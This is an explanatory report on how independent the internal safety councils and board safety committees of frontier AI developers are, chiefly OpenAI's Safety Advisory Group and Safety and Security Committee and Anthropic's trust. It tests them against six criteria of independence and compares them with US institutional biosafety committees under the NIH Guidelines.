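# How independent are AI developers' internal safety councils and board safety committees?

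## Safety review inside AI companies and six tests of independence

Frontier developers, of which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best known, train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. All three have created bodies to judge whether a model is too dangerous to train, use or release. Some are groups of senior staff, and others are committees of the board of directors. At Anthropic, a trust outside the company's hierarchy appoints part of the board. The reviewers judge products that bring in the company's revenue, and many draw a salary from the same company, so it matters how far they can go against management when they disagree.

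### What the reviewers decide on

Safety review can cover three decisions. The first is whether to start a training run, which commits large sums before anyone knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do. The second is whether to let the developer's own staff use the model, for instance to write code or run experiments. The third is whether to release the model to customers, which sometimes happens long after internal use began.

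The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. The act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so use by the company's own staff does not count. The review clause does not mention the decision to start training. The paper *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends a separate arrangement for decisions about in-house use, in which a team of staff would report on the risks and a higher board would decide. In one version, outside experts fill the board, though the company would still appoint them.

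Reviewers work from a safety framework, the developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each requires. For example, if a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon, a framework might require the company to tighten its security and block requests for such help before release. California requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, but lets them set the thresholds. They may also change the framework, but must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Even a careful review body therefore applies rules that the company can change.

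### How a company is governed

Management, meaning the chief executive and the other officers, runs a company from day to day, under the authority of the board of directors. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a company's business under the direction of its board. The board also normally has the power to dismiss the chief executive. In 2015, Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that let stockholders remove officers directly, according to *Gorman v. Salamone*, a note by the law firm Hodgson Russ.

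Stockholders elect the directors, and a majority of the votes can usually remove a director with or without cause. Directors cannot remove a fellow director. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* cites a 2010 decision, *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, for this rule.

A nonprofit or a trust can control a company's board while owning little of the company, because the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, can give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's trust holds a class of stock that carries no economic rights but elects a majority of the board, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the business, OpenAI Group, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has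 deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. A stake of that size does not control a board without special rights.

Boards delegate some of their work to committees of directors. Under the Delaware Code, a committee can exercise nearly all of the board's powers, but only as far as a board resolution or the bylaws allow, and it cannot amend the bylaws. A safety committee therefore has only the authority the board has granted it, and a board that granted this authority by resolution can ordinarily withdraw it by another resolution. Directors can also normally remove a difficult colleague from the committee, although they cannot remove that colleague from the board.

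A board observer may attend meetings and see the papers but is not a director and has no vote. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee in September 2026, is an observer on the commercial arm's board, as Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors may consider other people's interests only so far as this serves the stockholders financially, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter instead requires PBC directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people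 whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate. When control of an ordinary company is for sale, its directors must seek the highest price reasonably available, a duty lawyers call *Revlon*. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports a ruling that PBC directors need not pursue that price to the exclusion of the public benefit.

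The PBC form allows directors to put safety ahead of profit more than it requires them to. They can hold back a profitable model and defend that choice in court, but they also run little legal risk if they release it. The Delaware Code treats their balancing of interests as adequate so long as they were informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve the decision. Members of the public have no claim against them. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

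### Four kinds of review body

A staff council is a group of employees who examine the evidence on a model's risks and report to management. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council are examples. A designated officer, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, is one person responsible for carrying out the framework. A board committee consists of directors. OpenAI's is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board. An outside trust, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, has no post in the company and acts through its votes for directors.

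A company can have several of these bodies at once. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed addressed an open letter to its board members, Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

Board committees explicitly responsible for safety were rare until recently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers, and only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, got more than 25% on this point. Anthropic's score is now out of date. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the company's October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing shows a safety and risk committee of two directors.

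### The six tests

A review body is independent to the extent that it can reach a judgement management dislikes and have that judgement affect the company's decisions. Six tests cover different parts of this ability, and each has a strong and a weak answer.

| Test | Strong answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | People outside management choose the members, and management cannot remove them | The chief executive picks the members and can drop them at will |
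| Money and employment | Members' careers and wealth do not depend on the company | Members are employees or hold a lot of its stock |
| Information | Members see raw test results, question staff and can order tests of their own | Members read a summary by the team that built the model |
| Power and override | The body can forbid a decision, and nobody in management can reverse it | The body advises, and management may ignore the advice |
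| Timing of review | Review comes before training, before internal use and before release | Review starts once the company has announced a launch date |
| Disclosure | The body's decisions, dissents and any override become public | Outsiders learn what the company chooses to tell them |

Information is the hardest of these for a part-time body, because directors and trustees meet only occasionally, while managers work with the model every day. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a permanent team that checks how well the company's risk management works, is separate from senior management and reports directly to the board. Directors would then have a source of facts other than the managers under review, though Schuett concedes that senior management can capture such a team. Few developers have committed to one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier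 Safety Frameworks* gave seven of the twelve developers zero for internal audit, and the highest score was Microsoft's 50%.

A safety body with advisory power can recommend, one with power to delay can hold a decision until the company meets certain conditions, and one with a veto can forbid it. OpenAI's board committee has at least the power to delay. *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, a Dutch news report from Tweakers, describes the committee's right to postpone a release until it meets safety criteria. The strength of such a right depends on who judges the conditions. If the committee sets them and decides when the company has met them, a delay can last as long as a veto, but if management decides, the right is not much stronger than advice.

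An override is the right of another person or body to set aside a review body's decision. This right may appear in a company's documents far from the description of the review body. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule Anthropic's trust, even though the trust's board majority makes it look powerful.

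### Formal and practical power

A body's documents give it formal power, but its practical power is limited to what it could use and survive. Anthropic's trust can elect and remove most of the directors but has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit points out. To stop a launch that the board supports, the trust would have to replace directors and count on their successors to act. That is a lot of formal power, but it is a clumsy way to settle an argument about one model, and trustees would probably hesitate to use it except in a crisis.

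Employees on a staff council face this problem more personally, because the managers they might obstruct also decide their pay and promotion. Financial Express reported that OpenAI denied firing the three researchers for raising concerns, citing breaches of its rules on sensitive information, and that the researchers warned the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, colleagues on a review body may conclude that raising concerns is risky.

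Practical power is also hard to observe, and counting vetoes is not enough to measure it. If a committee has never blocked a release, it may be timid, or management may have fixed the problems in advance because it expected a refusal.

### What "independent director" leaves out

Companies often describe a board committee as independent because its members are independent directors, meaning board members who are not employees and have no material financial tie to the company beyond board pay. For companies on the New York Stock Exchange, the NYSE's *Listed Company Manual* has a more exact version. The board itself must determine that a director has "no material relationship" with the company. Certain ties then disqualify a director whatever the board thinks:

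- employment by the company within the last three years;
- more than $120,000 in direct pay from the company in any twelve months of that period, not counting board fees;
- a current job at a firm whose yearly payments to or from the company exceeded $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the last three years.

Further bars cover auditors, close relatives and executives who sit on each other's pay committees.

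The exchange says its concern is independence from management, so even a large shareholding does not by itself prevent a director from counting as independent. This makes sense for an audit committee, since a large shareholder has a strong reason to catch managers who cheat. It suits safety review much less well, because pressure to release a model comes partly from shareholders, and a director with a large stake gains from the launch just as the chief executive does.

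Friendship is not among the bars, nor is it among the manual's examples of material relationships, which range from banking to family ties. That list is open-ended, though, so a board could count a close friendship if it wished. The definition does not cover shared outlook at all, so a director who believes that the company must stay ahead of its rivals, almost regardless of the consequences, qualifies as easily as a sceptic.

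The definition also doesn't cover where directors get their facts. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's own officers and employees. If the board of a listed company has found that a director meets the exchange's criteria, the Code also presumes that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which he or she is not a party. Rebutting that presumption in court requires "substantial and particularized facts."

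The NYSE exempts listed companies from some of these rules when one holder has more than half of the votes for directors. These companies do not need an independent majority on the board or an independent nominating committee, the group that picks board candidates. Nasdaq has a similar exemption. Anthropic qualifies for it because of the trust's power over the board, although that power is intended to keep the board independent. The company is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee, KSL reported.

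### A veto with two days' notice

An invented company can illustrate how a committee might pass some of the tests and fail others. Tarn, a frontier developer, has a safety committee of three directors. A nonprofit appoints them, and none of them owns Tarn stock. The committee can veto any release, and neither the chief executive nor the full board can override its veto. On the tests of appointment, money and power, the committee is about as independent as possible.

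Tarn finishes training a model in March. From April its engineers use the model to write code on the company's own servers. In May the sales team signs up customers for a launch on 20 June. On 18 June the committee receives a thirty-page summary from the team that built the model, and learns that the result of one test of the model's hacking ability was just under the limit in Tarn's framework. The members want an outside laboratory to repeat the test, which would take three weeks.

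The committee members have the right to refuse. But refusing would make Tarn break its contracts over a doubt they cannot substantiate, and all the engineers who could resolve that doubt report to the chief executive. The committee approves the launch and asks for the outside test afterwards.

Nobody at Tarn has broken a rule. The veto covered only release, so it did not apply during the roughly eleven weeks when the model was already in use on the company's servers. Tarn announces that its independent safety committee approved the model, and a reader of that announcement cannot tell whether the review took two days or two months. If the committee members had seen the same test result in March, before the sales team had promised anything, a three-week delay would have done the company very little harm. Tarn's staff council did see the result in March, but its members work for the chief executive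 and can only advise.

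## Institutional biosafety committees as a yardstick

In-house safety review is much older in biology than in AI. Nearly fifty years ago, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) introduced safety rules for experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of genetic material. An institution that takes NIH money for such work must have an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) to apply the rules. Like an AI company's safety council, the committee belongs to the organisation whose work it reviews, and most of its members may be that organisation's own staff. But researchers cannot start a risky experiment until the committee approves it, and NIH can withdraw funds from an institution that allows one to start without approval.

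The current edition of the *NIH Guidelines* (NIH, 2024) also covers chemically synthesized genetic material. If an institution receives NIH support for this kind of research, the Guidelines apply to all of its recombinant work, including projects funded by a company or charity. They generally don't apply to firms without NIH funding, although NIH encourages those firms to comply voluntarily.

### Who sits on the committee

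An IBC must have at least five members who together know the technology well enough to assess the safety of an experiment and identify risks to public health or the environment. At least two must have no tie to the institution apart from serving on the committee. These members represent the surrounding community, and NIH suggests choosing local health officials or people active in medical or environmental matters. If the institution does certain work with plants or animals, the committee also needs a member who knows how to contain them.

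Some institutions must also appoint a biological safety officer, who sits on the committee. The requirement applies to those that grow cultures of more than 10 litres, work with gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows), or use either of the two strictest of the four biosafety levels. Each level is a set of laboratory practices, equipment and building features. The officer inspects laboratories, investigates accidents and reports problems to both the committee and the institution.

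Members may not review or approve a project if they have worked on it, expect to work on it or have a direct financial interest in it. They may still answer the committee's questions about it. This rule applies to each project separately, so two members from neighboring laboratories can review each other's experiments.

Each institution registers its committee with NIH and sends an annual report with the members' names, roles and biographical sketches. NIH's Office of Science Policy checks the membership against the requirements and approves it.

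### Which experiments have to wait

The Guidelines define the start of an experiment as the moment when someone introduces recombinant or synthetic genetic material into an organism, cell or virus. A researcher can plan the work and apply for grants without the committee, but for most risky work she needs its approval before she makes the first modified cell.

| Kind of experiment | Example | What has to happen before it starts |
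|---|---|---|
| Drug resistance that could make a disease harder to control | Giving a microbe a resistance it is not known to acquire naturally | The NIH Director and the IBC both approve |
| Genes for extremely potent toxins | Cloning the gene for botulinum toxin | NIH's Office of Science Policy and the IBC both approve |
| Gene transfer into people | A gene-therapy trial | The IBC at the trial site and all other responsible authorities approve |
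| Work with pathogens, many animal experiments, large cultures, gene drives | Adding a gene to a bacterium that causes human disease | The IBC approves |
| Low-risk work at the lowest biosafety level | Creating certain genetically modified mice | Nothing, but the researcher notifies the IBC as she starts, and it reviews the work afterwards |
| Exempt work | Using an exact copy of a DNA sequence that exists in nature | Nothing |

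For the drug-resistance experiments, NIH also publishes the proposal and gives the public at least 15 days to comment.

Two further rules limit what a local committee can permit. If the Guidelines do not explicitly cover an experiment, the committee may not authorise it until NIH has decided how strictly the laboratory must contain it. With a few exceptions, only NIH can allow a laboratory to use weaker containment than the Guidelines specify. A committee under pressure to relax a requirement therefore usually lacks the authority to do so.

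### One protocol from submission to approval

Suppose a university microbiologist wants to give *Salmonella* a jellyfish gene that makes it glow, so she can watch under a microscope how it moves through gut tissue. NIH puts *Salmonella* in the second of its four risk groups, which covers agents that rarely cause serious disease in people and can often be treated.

She first assesses the risk herself and proposes biosafety level 2, the usual level for this group. Then she files a signed registration document with the committee. It describes the source of the DNA, the inserted sequence, the organism that will receive it, what will carry it there, the protein she hopes to produce, and how she will contain the result.

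The committee makes its own assessment of the containment level and reviews her facilities, procedures and staff training. If the university has a biological safety officer, that person can tell the other members the results of her laboratory's last inspection. A committee member who collaborates with her on the project takes no part in the review.

One member notices that the loop of DNA that will carry the jellyfish gene also carries a gene for antibiotic resistance, which laboratories commonly use to pick out the bacteria that took up the new DNA. If doctors rely on that antibiotic against *Salmonella*, and the bacterium is not known to acquire the resistance naturally, the experiment may need the NIH Director's approval too. The committee can ask NIH to decide whether it does. The microbiologist switches to a harmless marker instead, the committee approves the revised plan, and she can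 start.

How long approval takes depends partly on how often the committee meets. Kansas State University's *IBC Meeting Minutes* lists one meeting a month from June 2025 to March 2026, so a researcher there who narrowly missed a meeting might wait about a month for the next. After approval, she must bring any change in the protocol back to the committee, which also reviews ongoing research periodically.

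If the committee had refused, she could not have begun, though she could have revised her plan and tried again. The Guidelines contain no appeal procedure, and they do not authorize a dean or university president to approve an experiment in the committee's place. NIH's approval could not have replaced the committee's either, since the most sensitive experiments need both. She could have petitioned NIH to exempt the work from the Guidelines, but she would have had to notify the committee.

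The university has some influence over the process. NIH holds it ultimately responsible for the committee's effectiveness and allows it to write procedures that the committee must follow, which could, for instance, require a second hearing. But the president's permission would not replace the committee's approval, which the researcher still needs.

### How independent the committee is

By the six tests, an IBC is strong on power and timing and much weaker on appointment and money. The institution creates the committee and chooses its members. Under the Alabama College of Osteopathic Medicine's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Charter* (2021), the dean appoints the chair, and the biosafety officer and the director of safety and security have permanent seats because of their jobs. Members without permanent seats serve three-year terms that can be renewed without limit. Renewable terms make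 it easy to drop a difficult member by letting the term expire, with no formal dismissal.

*IBC Self Assessment* (2014), a checklist for institutions, classes even a formal appointment as recommended rather than required. NIH approves the membership, which offers some protection because it can reject a committee that has too few outsiders or lacks the necessary expertise. But the Guidelines do not protect a qualified member whom the institution wants to replace with another qualified person.

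The main financial problem is that most members are likely to be paid by the institution they review. Research grants support the whole university, so members may have reason to keep projects moving even when they have no stake in a particular one. The conflict-of-interest rule does not cover this shared interest. On the smallest committee allowed, three insiders can outvote the two unaffiliated members, and a committee of fifteen still needs only two unaffiliated members.

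NIH relaxes the conflict rule further for companies that comply voluntarily. Their employees may review projects in which they have a direct financial interest, provided they do not work on them. Only unaffiliated members remain subject to the full bar, and payment for serving on the committee does not count as an affiliation. The exception has a practical justification, since a firm that pays its staff partly in shares might otherwise have to disqualify nearly all of them. An AI company that copied the IBC would face the same problem.

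The committee is better informed than its composition would suggest. The researcher writes the application and makes the first risk assessment, so the members depend partly on her candour. But they see the actual plan and assess the laboratory themselves, and the safety officer inspects it. It is less clear whether they have enough time and staff to do this well. When NIH announced a reform of biosafety oversight in September 2025, it invited university leaders to reassess whether their IBCs receive as much support as the committees that review research on people and animals.

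Before 2025, institutions had to release their biosafety committees' minutes only on request. NIH also encouraged them to open committee meetings to the public when they could do so without compromising privacy or commercial secrets. Since 2025, NIH has expected institutions to publish the minutes without being asked.

### What stands behind the committee

An IBC can refuse its own institution's researchers because NIH makes compliance with the Guidelines a condition of its grants. If someone runs an experiment without the required approval, NIH can suspend, limit or end its funding for that project and for other recombinant research at the same institution. Or it can require the institution to get NIH's permission before starting any recombinant project.

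These penalties can apply even if a private sponsor paid for the offending experiment. They can also hurt researchers who did nothing wrong, so those researchers and the university's leaders have a reason to stop anyone from bypassing the committee. An AI company's safety body lacks this support if only the managers or directors who disagree with its decision can enforce it.

The second support is incident reporting. Institutions must tell NIH within 30 days about significant problems, breaches of the Guidelines, and research-related accidents or illnesses. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, they must immediately report a spill or accident that clearly exposes someone at biosafety level 2, or that may have exposed someone at level 3 or 4.

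Most of this depends on the institution reporting its own failures. Anyone may inform NIH of a violation, but the institution then investigates, usually through its IBC, and sends NIH the report. NIH periodically inspects laboratories at the highest containment level and inspects others when it sees a need.

### How well the committees have worked

The best-known evidence on how well IBCs perform is about twenty years old. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small Texas watchdog group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked several hundred committees for their minutes. Many institutions did not supply usable ones. In its report, *Mandate for Failure*, the group concluded that many committees met rarely or approved research with little discussion.

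Minutes are an imperfect measure of review, because a committee may argue about a protocol for an hour and record one line. The Sunshine Project was also hostile to much of the biodefence research these committees approved. Neither point excuses an institution that withheld minutes it had to release under the Guidelines, because without them nobody outside could tell whether its committee was reviewing protocols carefully.

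Margaret Race and Edward Hammond published a critical evaluation of IBCs in *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism* in 2008. Peer review at the journal added scholarly scrutiny to the Sunshine Project's criticisms, but the article is not an independent check on them because Hammond ran the group.

A strict reporting duty can go unmet for a year if the only people who know about an accident work for the institution, as a case at Texas A&M University showed. In 2006, a laboratory worker there became infected with *Brucella*, a bacterium that the government regulates as a potential weapon. The university did not report the infection to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, until 2007, after the Sunshine Project had requested its records. The CDC suspended the university's work with such agents, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million. The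 case is not a direct test of an IBC, because the university broke the CDC's rules on dangerous pathogens, which are separate from the NIH Guidelines.

Critics also object to commercial committees. Some institutions, including hospitals that take part in gene-therapy trials, pay an outside firm to run their IBC. The firm's reviewers do not work alongside the researchers, which removes one source of pressure. But the institution can take its business elsewhere, so a firm known for refusing proposals may lose work to a more lenient rival. AI companies would create the same incentive if they paid their own outside reviewers.

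### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Some of the secrecy that the Sunshine Project encountered has since ended. In a 2025 notice, NIH committed to posting the rosters of all registered committees, with each member's name and role, from June 1 of that year. Institutions must now post the approved minutes of every meeting since that date on a public website.

A larger reform began in September 2025, when NIH launched its biosafety modernisation initiative. It held six regional listening sessions and considered more than two hundred comments. On August 19, 2026, it published a draft policy to replace the Guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which contains the draft, would extend the committees' remit from genetic engineering to nearly all laboratory research with biological material that could harm people, including unmodified pathogens. It would also remove genetically modified plants from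 their remit.

Several of the proposals concern independence. The conflict rule would cover "any other conflict of interest" as well as involvement in a project and direct financial interest, so a close personal tie could disqualify a member. The two unaffiliated members would need to have votes, which the current membership rule does not specify. Approvals would last at most three years, after which the researcher would need a new review.

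The draft would have NIH give up some of its control over who sits on the committees. NIH now approves each committee's membership. It would instead approve a written assurance from the institution every four years, and the institution would keep an up-to-date roster on its website. The assurance would also have to disclose whether an outside organisation administers the committee. Replacing federal approval of members with public rosters would help only if people read the rosters.

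The draft would also let a single member or a small group approve some lower-risk work on the committee's behalf, which the current rules forbid, according to a comparison table by NIH (2026). Some of this work, such as research with unmodified Risk Group 2 pathogens, does not need an IBC's approval under the Guidelines today, so the change would add review for those projects. For certain genetically modified organisms, however, one employee could approve a project, and the unaffiliated members would discuss that approval at the next meeting, if at all.

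Incident reporting rules would become stricter in some ways and looser in others. Institutions would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours or as soon as they become aware of them, and send a full report within 30 days. They would no longer report minor accidents at the two lower biosafety levels to NIH. But they would have to publish reports of both serious incidents and minor accidents on their websites for at least five years, with permitted redactions. NIH (2026) has also drafted a compulsory template for committee minutes.

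A separate channel would collect confidential reports of near misses. NIH could not use these reports for enforcement unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment. This protection is meant to encourage people to report more by giving them less to fear. A similar channel would suit an AI company whose staff worry about the consequences of raising a problem.

None of this is in force yet. NIH set a comment deadline of October 19, 2026, and its *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) planned a final policy for that autumn. The policy would take effect six months after publication, so IBCs will work under the 2024 Guidelines until well into 2027.

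The US government has decided that local review is not enough for the most dangerous experiments. On July 28, 2026, it published a policy on gain-of-function research, which is work that can make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. The policy forbids federal funding for seven categories of this research, including experiments that turn bird flu into a human pathogen (Wain-Hobson, 2026, *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). Research that might fall into these categories can receive federal money only after review by the institution, the funding agency and an independent body that serves the whole government, according to *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain of Function Research*, a summary by the law firm Butler Snow.

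According to the *Washington Update* from FASEB, a federation of biological societies, institutions must also set up a local review entity for this work, and both they and their researchers must attest that a proposed project does not meet the definition of dangerous research. NIH has paused research it funds that might meet that definition until it settles its own procedures. Wain-Hobson, a critic of risky virology, welcomed the decision to judge borderline work case by case, arguing that no list can anticipate every experiment.

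### Where the comparison stops

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) applies the NIH Guidelines. It can decide that a laboratory needs stricter containment, but its institution cannot rewrite the Guidelines to allow an experiment they would otherwise rule out. Because an AI company can rewrite its own safety framework, a review body there would have less secure independence even if it had the same membership and powers as an IBC.

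Universities also have less at stake in an IBC's decisions than AI companies have in a safety committee's. When an IBC delays the *Salmonella* study, one laboratory loses a few weeks and the university is barely affected. A safety committee that holds back a frontier model may be holding back its company's main source of new revenue. Even a good record of IBC refusals would therefore be weak evidence that a similar committee could withstand the pressure inside an AI company.

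IBCs also have a narrower task, which is mainly to judge whether a particular laboratory can contain a particular organism. A company that releases a model gives up most of its control over how people use it, so its reviewers must judge what millions of users might do with it as well as whether the company's own precautions work. An IBC's approval before an experiment is most like a review before training or internal use, when the model is still on the company's servers.

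The largest difference is how much the reviewers can know at that point. The microbiologist can name her bacterium, the gene she will insert and the protein it will make. Her committee can look up the bacterium's risk group and compare her plan with decades of similar work. NIH concedes that risk assessment is "ultimately a subjective process," but the committee at least has a description of what it is assessing. Before a training run, an AI company can describe the data, the computing power and the method. It can estimate from earlier models what the new one will be able to do, but it may discover some dangerous abilities only by testing the model during or after training.

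A committee that approved training in advance would therefore approve a set of precautions: who can use the model while it trains, which tests the staff will run and when, and which results would make them stop. It would need to meet again as the results came in. IBCs already do something similar when a researcher changes her protocol, although she usually knows about the change, while a model can gain an ability without anyone intending it.

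Biologists sometimes cannot predict how an organism will behave, and NIH advises them to start with pessimistic assumptions. If an organism combines genes from several sources, researchers should first assume that each gene will work as it did in its original host. For gene drives, NIH suggests considering stricter containment until there is enough data to justify relaxing it. An AI company could likewise apply to every new model, from the start of training, the safeguards it would use for a more dangerous one. The company would still have to decide how dangerous a model to assume, because California's law leaves the thresholds to developers. By contrast, a biologist planning an experiment that the Guidelines do not cover has to wait for NIH to set the containment level.

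## OpenAI's staff advisory group and board safety committee

OpenAI writes the safety rules that its two safety bodies apply, whereas a biosafety committee applies rules written by NIH. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a staff council, advises management. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees management's decisions and can stop a release. It belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC. Since October 2025, the SSC's powers have also rested on agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so OpenAI has to tell outside officials before it changes them.

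### What the Safety Advisory Group does

OpenAI created the SAG in December 2023 as part of its first safety framework, according to AGORA's database entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The group now works under the April 2025 second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, but the 2025 version is still the published one.

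The framework deals with severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it could significantly increase an existing danger, for instance by enabling someone with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. It is Critical if it could create a new kind of danger, for instance by breaking into many well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it needs them during development as well.

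The SAG's members are leaders from several parts of OpenAI. However they are chosen for the group, management appointed them to their jobs and can remove them from those jobs.

The advisory group works from two reports. The Capabilities Report contains the results of automated tests and any observations that affect how to interpret them. After reading it, the group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour or a study by an outside laboratory.

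The Safeguards Report lists the ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protections work, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release.

The SAG approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear, and it can seek an independent expert's opinion on the evidence. On deployment, however, it only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. Management can therefore release a model that the SAG considers unsafe unless the board committee steps in, whereas a biosafety committee's refusal is binding.

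Management can also decide without the group when the framework does not apply. The framework covers a new model or update only if it could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an earlier Safeguards Report does not address. Someone has to notice that possibility before the SAG can rule on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from November 2026, describes safety reviews as a model moves from research to internal use and then to customers. According to the post, OpenAI may consult the SAG on these decisions, and the SSC oversees them.

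Two other provisions could influence the group's judgement. Its members must try to keep their recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. They must also take account of what rivals have already released. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only after confirming the facts and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Even with these conditions, the exception makes OpenAI's standard depend partly on the conduct of its least careful competitor.

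OpenAI promises to document the reports the advisory group receives and the reasons for the group's decisions. Employees may ask for a summary, with limits for highly sensitive information. Staff could therefore find out if management had released a model against the group's advice, and the framework gives them a channel for reporting suspected violations.

The quality of the reports depends on the people who run the tests. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this, saying the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

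### A second framework with a smaller role for the group

In May 2026 OpenAI published another set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California and EU law. The SAG is one of several bodies and officers that may propose changes to the framework, and the legal department oversees the updating process. The SAG's recommendations also inform the written justification that OpenAI must produce when it accepts a risk.

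Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, calls the new legal framework a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. It objects that the legal framework does not make the SAG responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether its safeguards are sufficient. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the legal framework, so the coalition doubts OpenAI's commitment to duties that appear only in the Preparedness Framework. The difference between the two may be smaller than this suggests, because the legal framework cites the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. A court would have to decide whether that citation makes the SAG's larger role enforceable.

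The SAG is easy to confuse with two other groups. OpenAI planned a Frontier Risk Council in December 2025 to bring experienced cyber defenders into contact with its staff, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*. The Mission Advisory Council, which also received the dismissed researchers' open letter, has no role in approving models under the legal framework or the California agreement, so it has no documented power to delay or stop a model.

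### How the board committee lost its chief executive

When OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC in May 2024, employees outnumbered outsiders on it two to one. Four directors led it: board chair Bret Taylor, chief executive Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. The other five members were senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, security and alignment. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes, so Altman, whom the board had dismissed and reinstated six months earlier, was helping to judge processes he ran.

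One recommendation from that review was to make the committee independent. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced the change in September. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Altman, Taylor and the five employees left the committee.

The committee also gained the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns. But OpenAI's announcement said the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board," on which Altman still sat. The announcement did not explain what would happen if the committee and the board disagreed.

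In the announcement, OpenAI also promised a single framework, approved by the committee, with clear criteria for launching models. Under the legal framework of May 2026, staff instead present material updates to the committee "for oversight." If their approval were required, members could reject a rule they considered too weak. Oversight might work the same way in practice, but the legal framework does not require OpenAI to get their consent before making changes.

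### The members and their ties

The committee still had four members in November 2025, according to O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. If nobody has left since, the members are:

| Member | Background | Seat on the PBC's board |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Professor of machine learning | Observer, no vote |
| Adam D'Angelo | Co-founder and chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Director |
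| Paul Nakasone | Former head of US Cyber Command | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Director |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | Observer, no vote |

Raj reported that Christiano worked on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021. While there, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether a model might threaten the people who built it. He left OpenAI long enough ago that the New York Stock Exchange's three-year bar on former employees would not disqualify him as an independent director.

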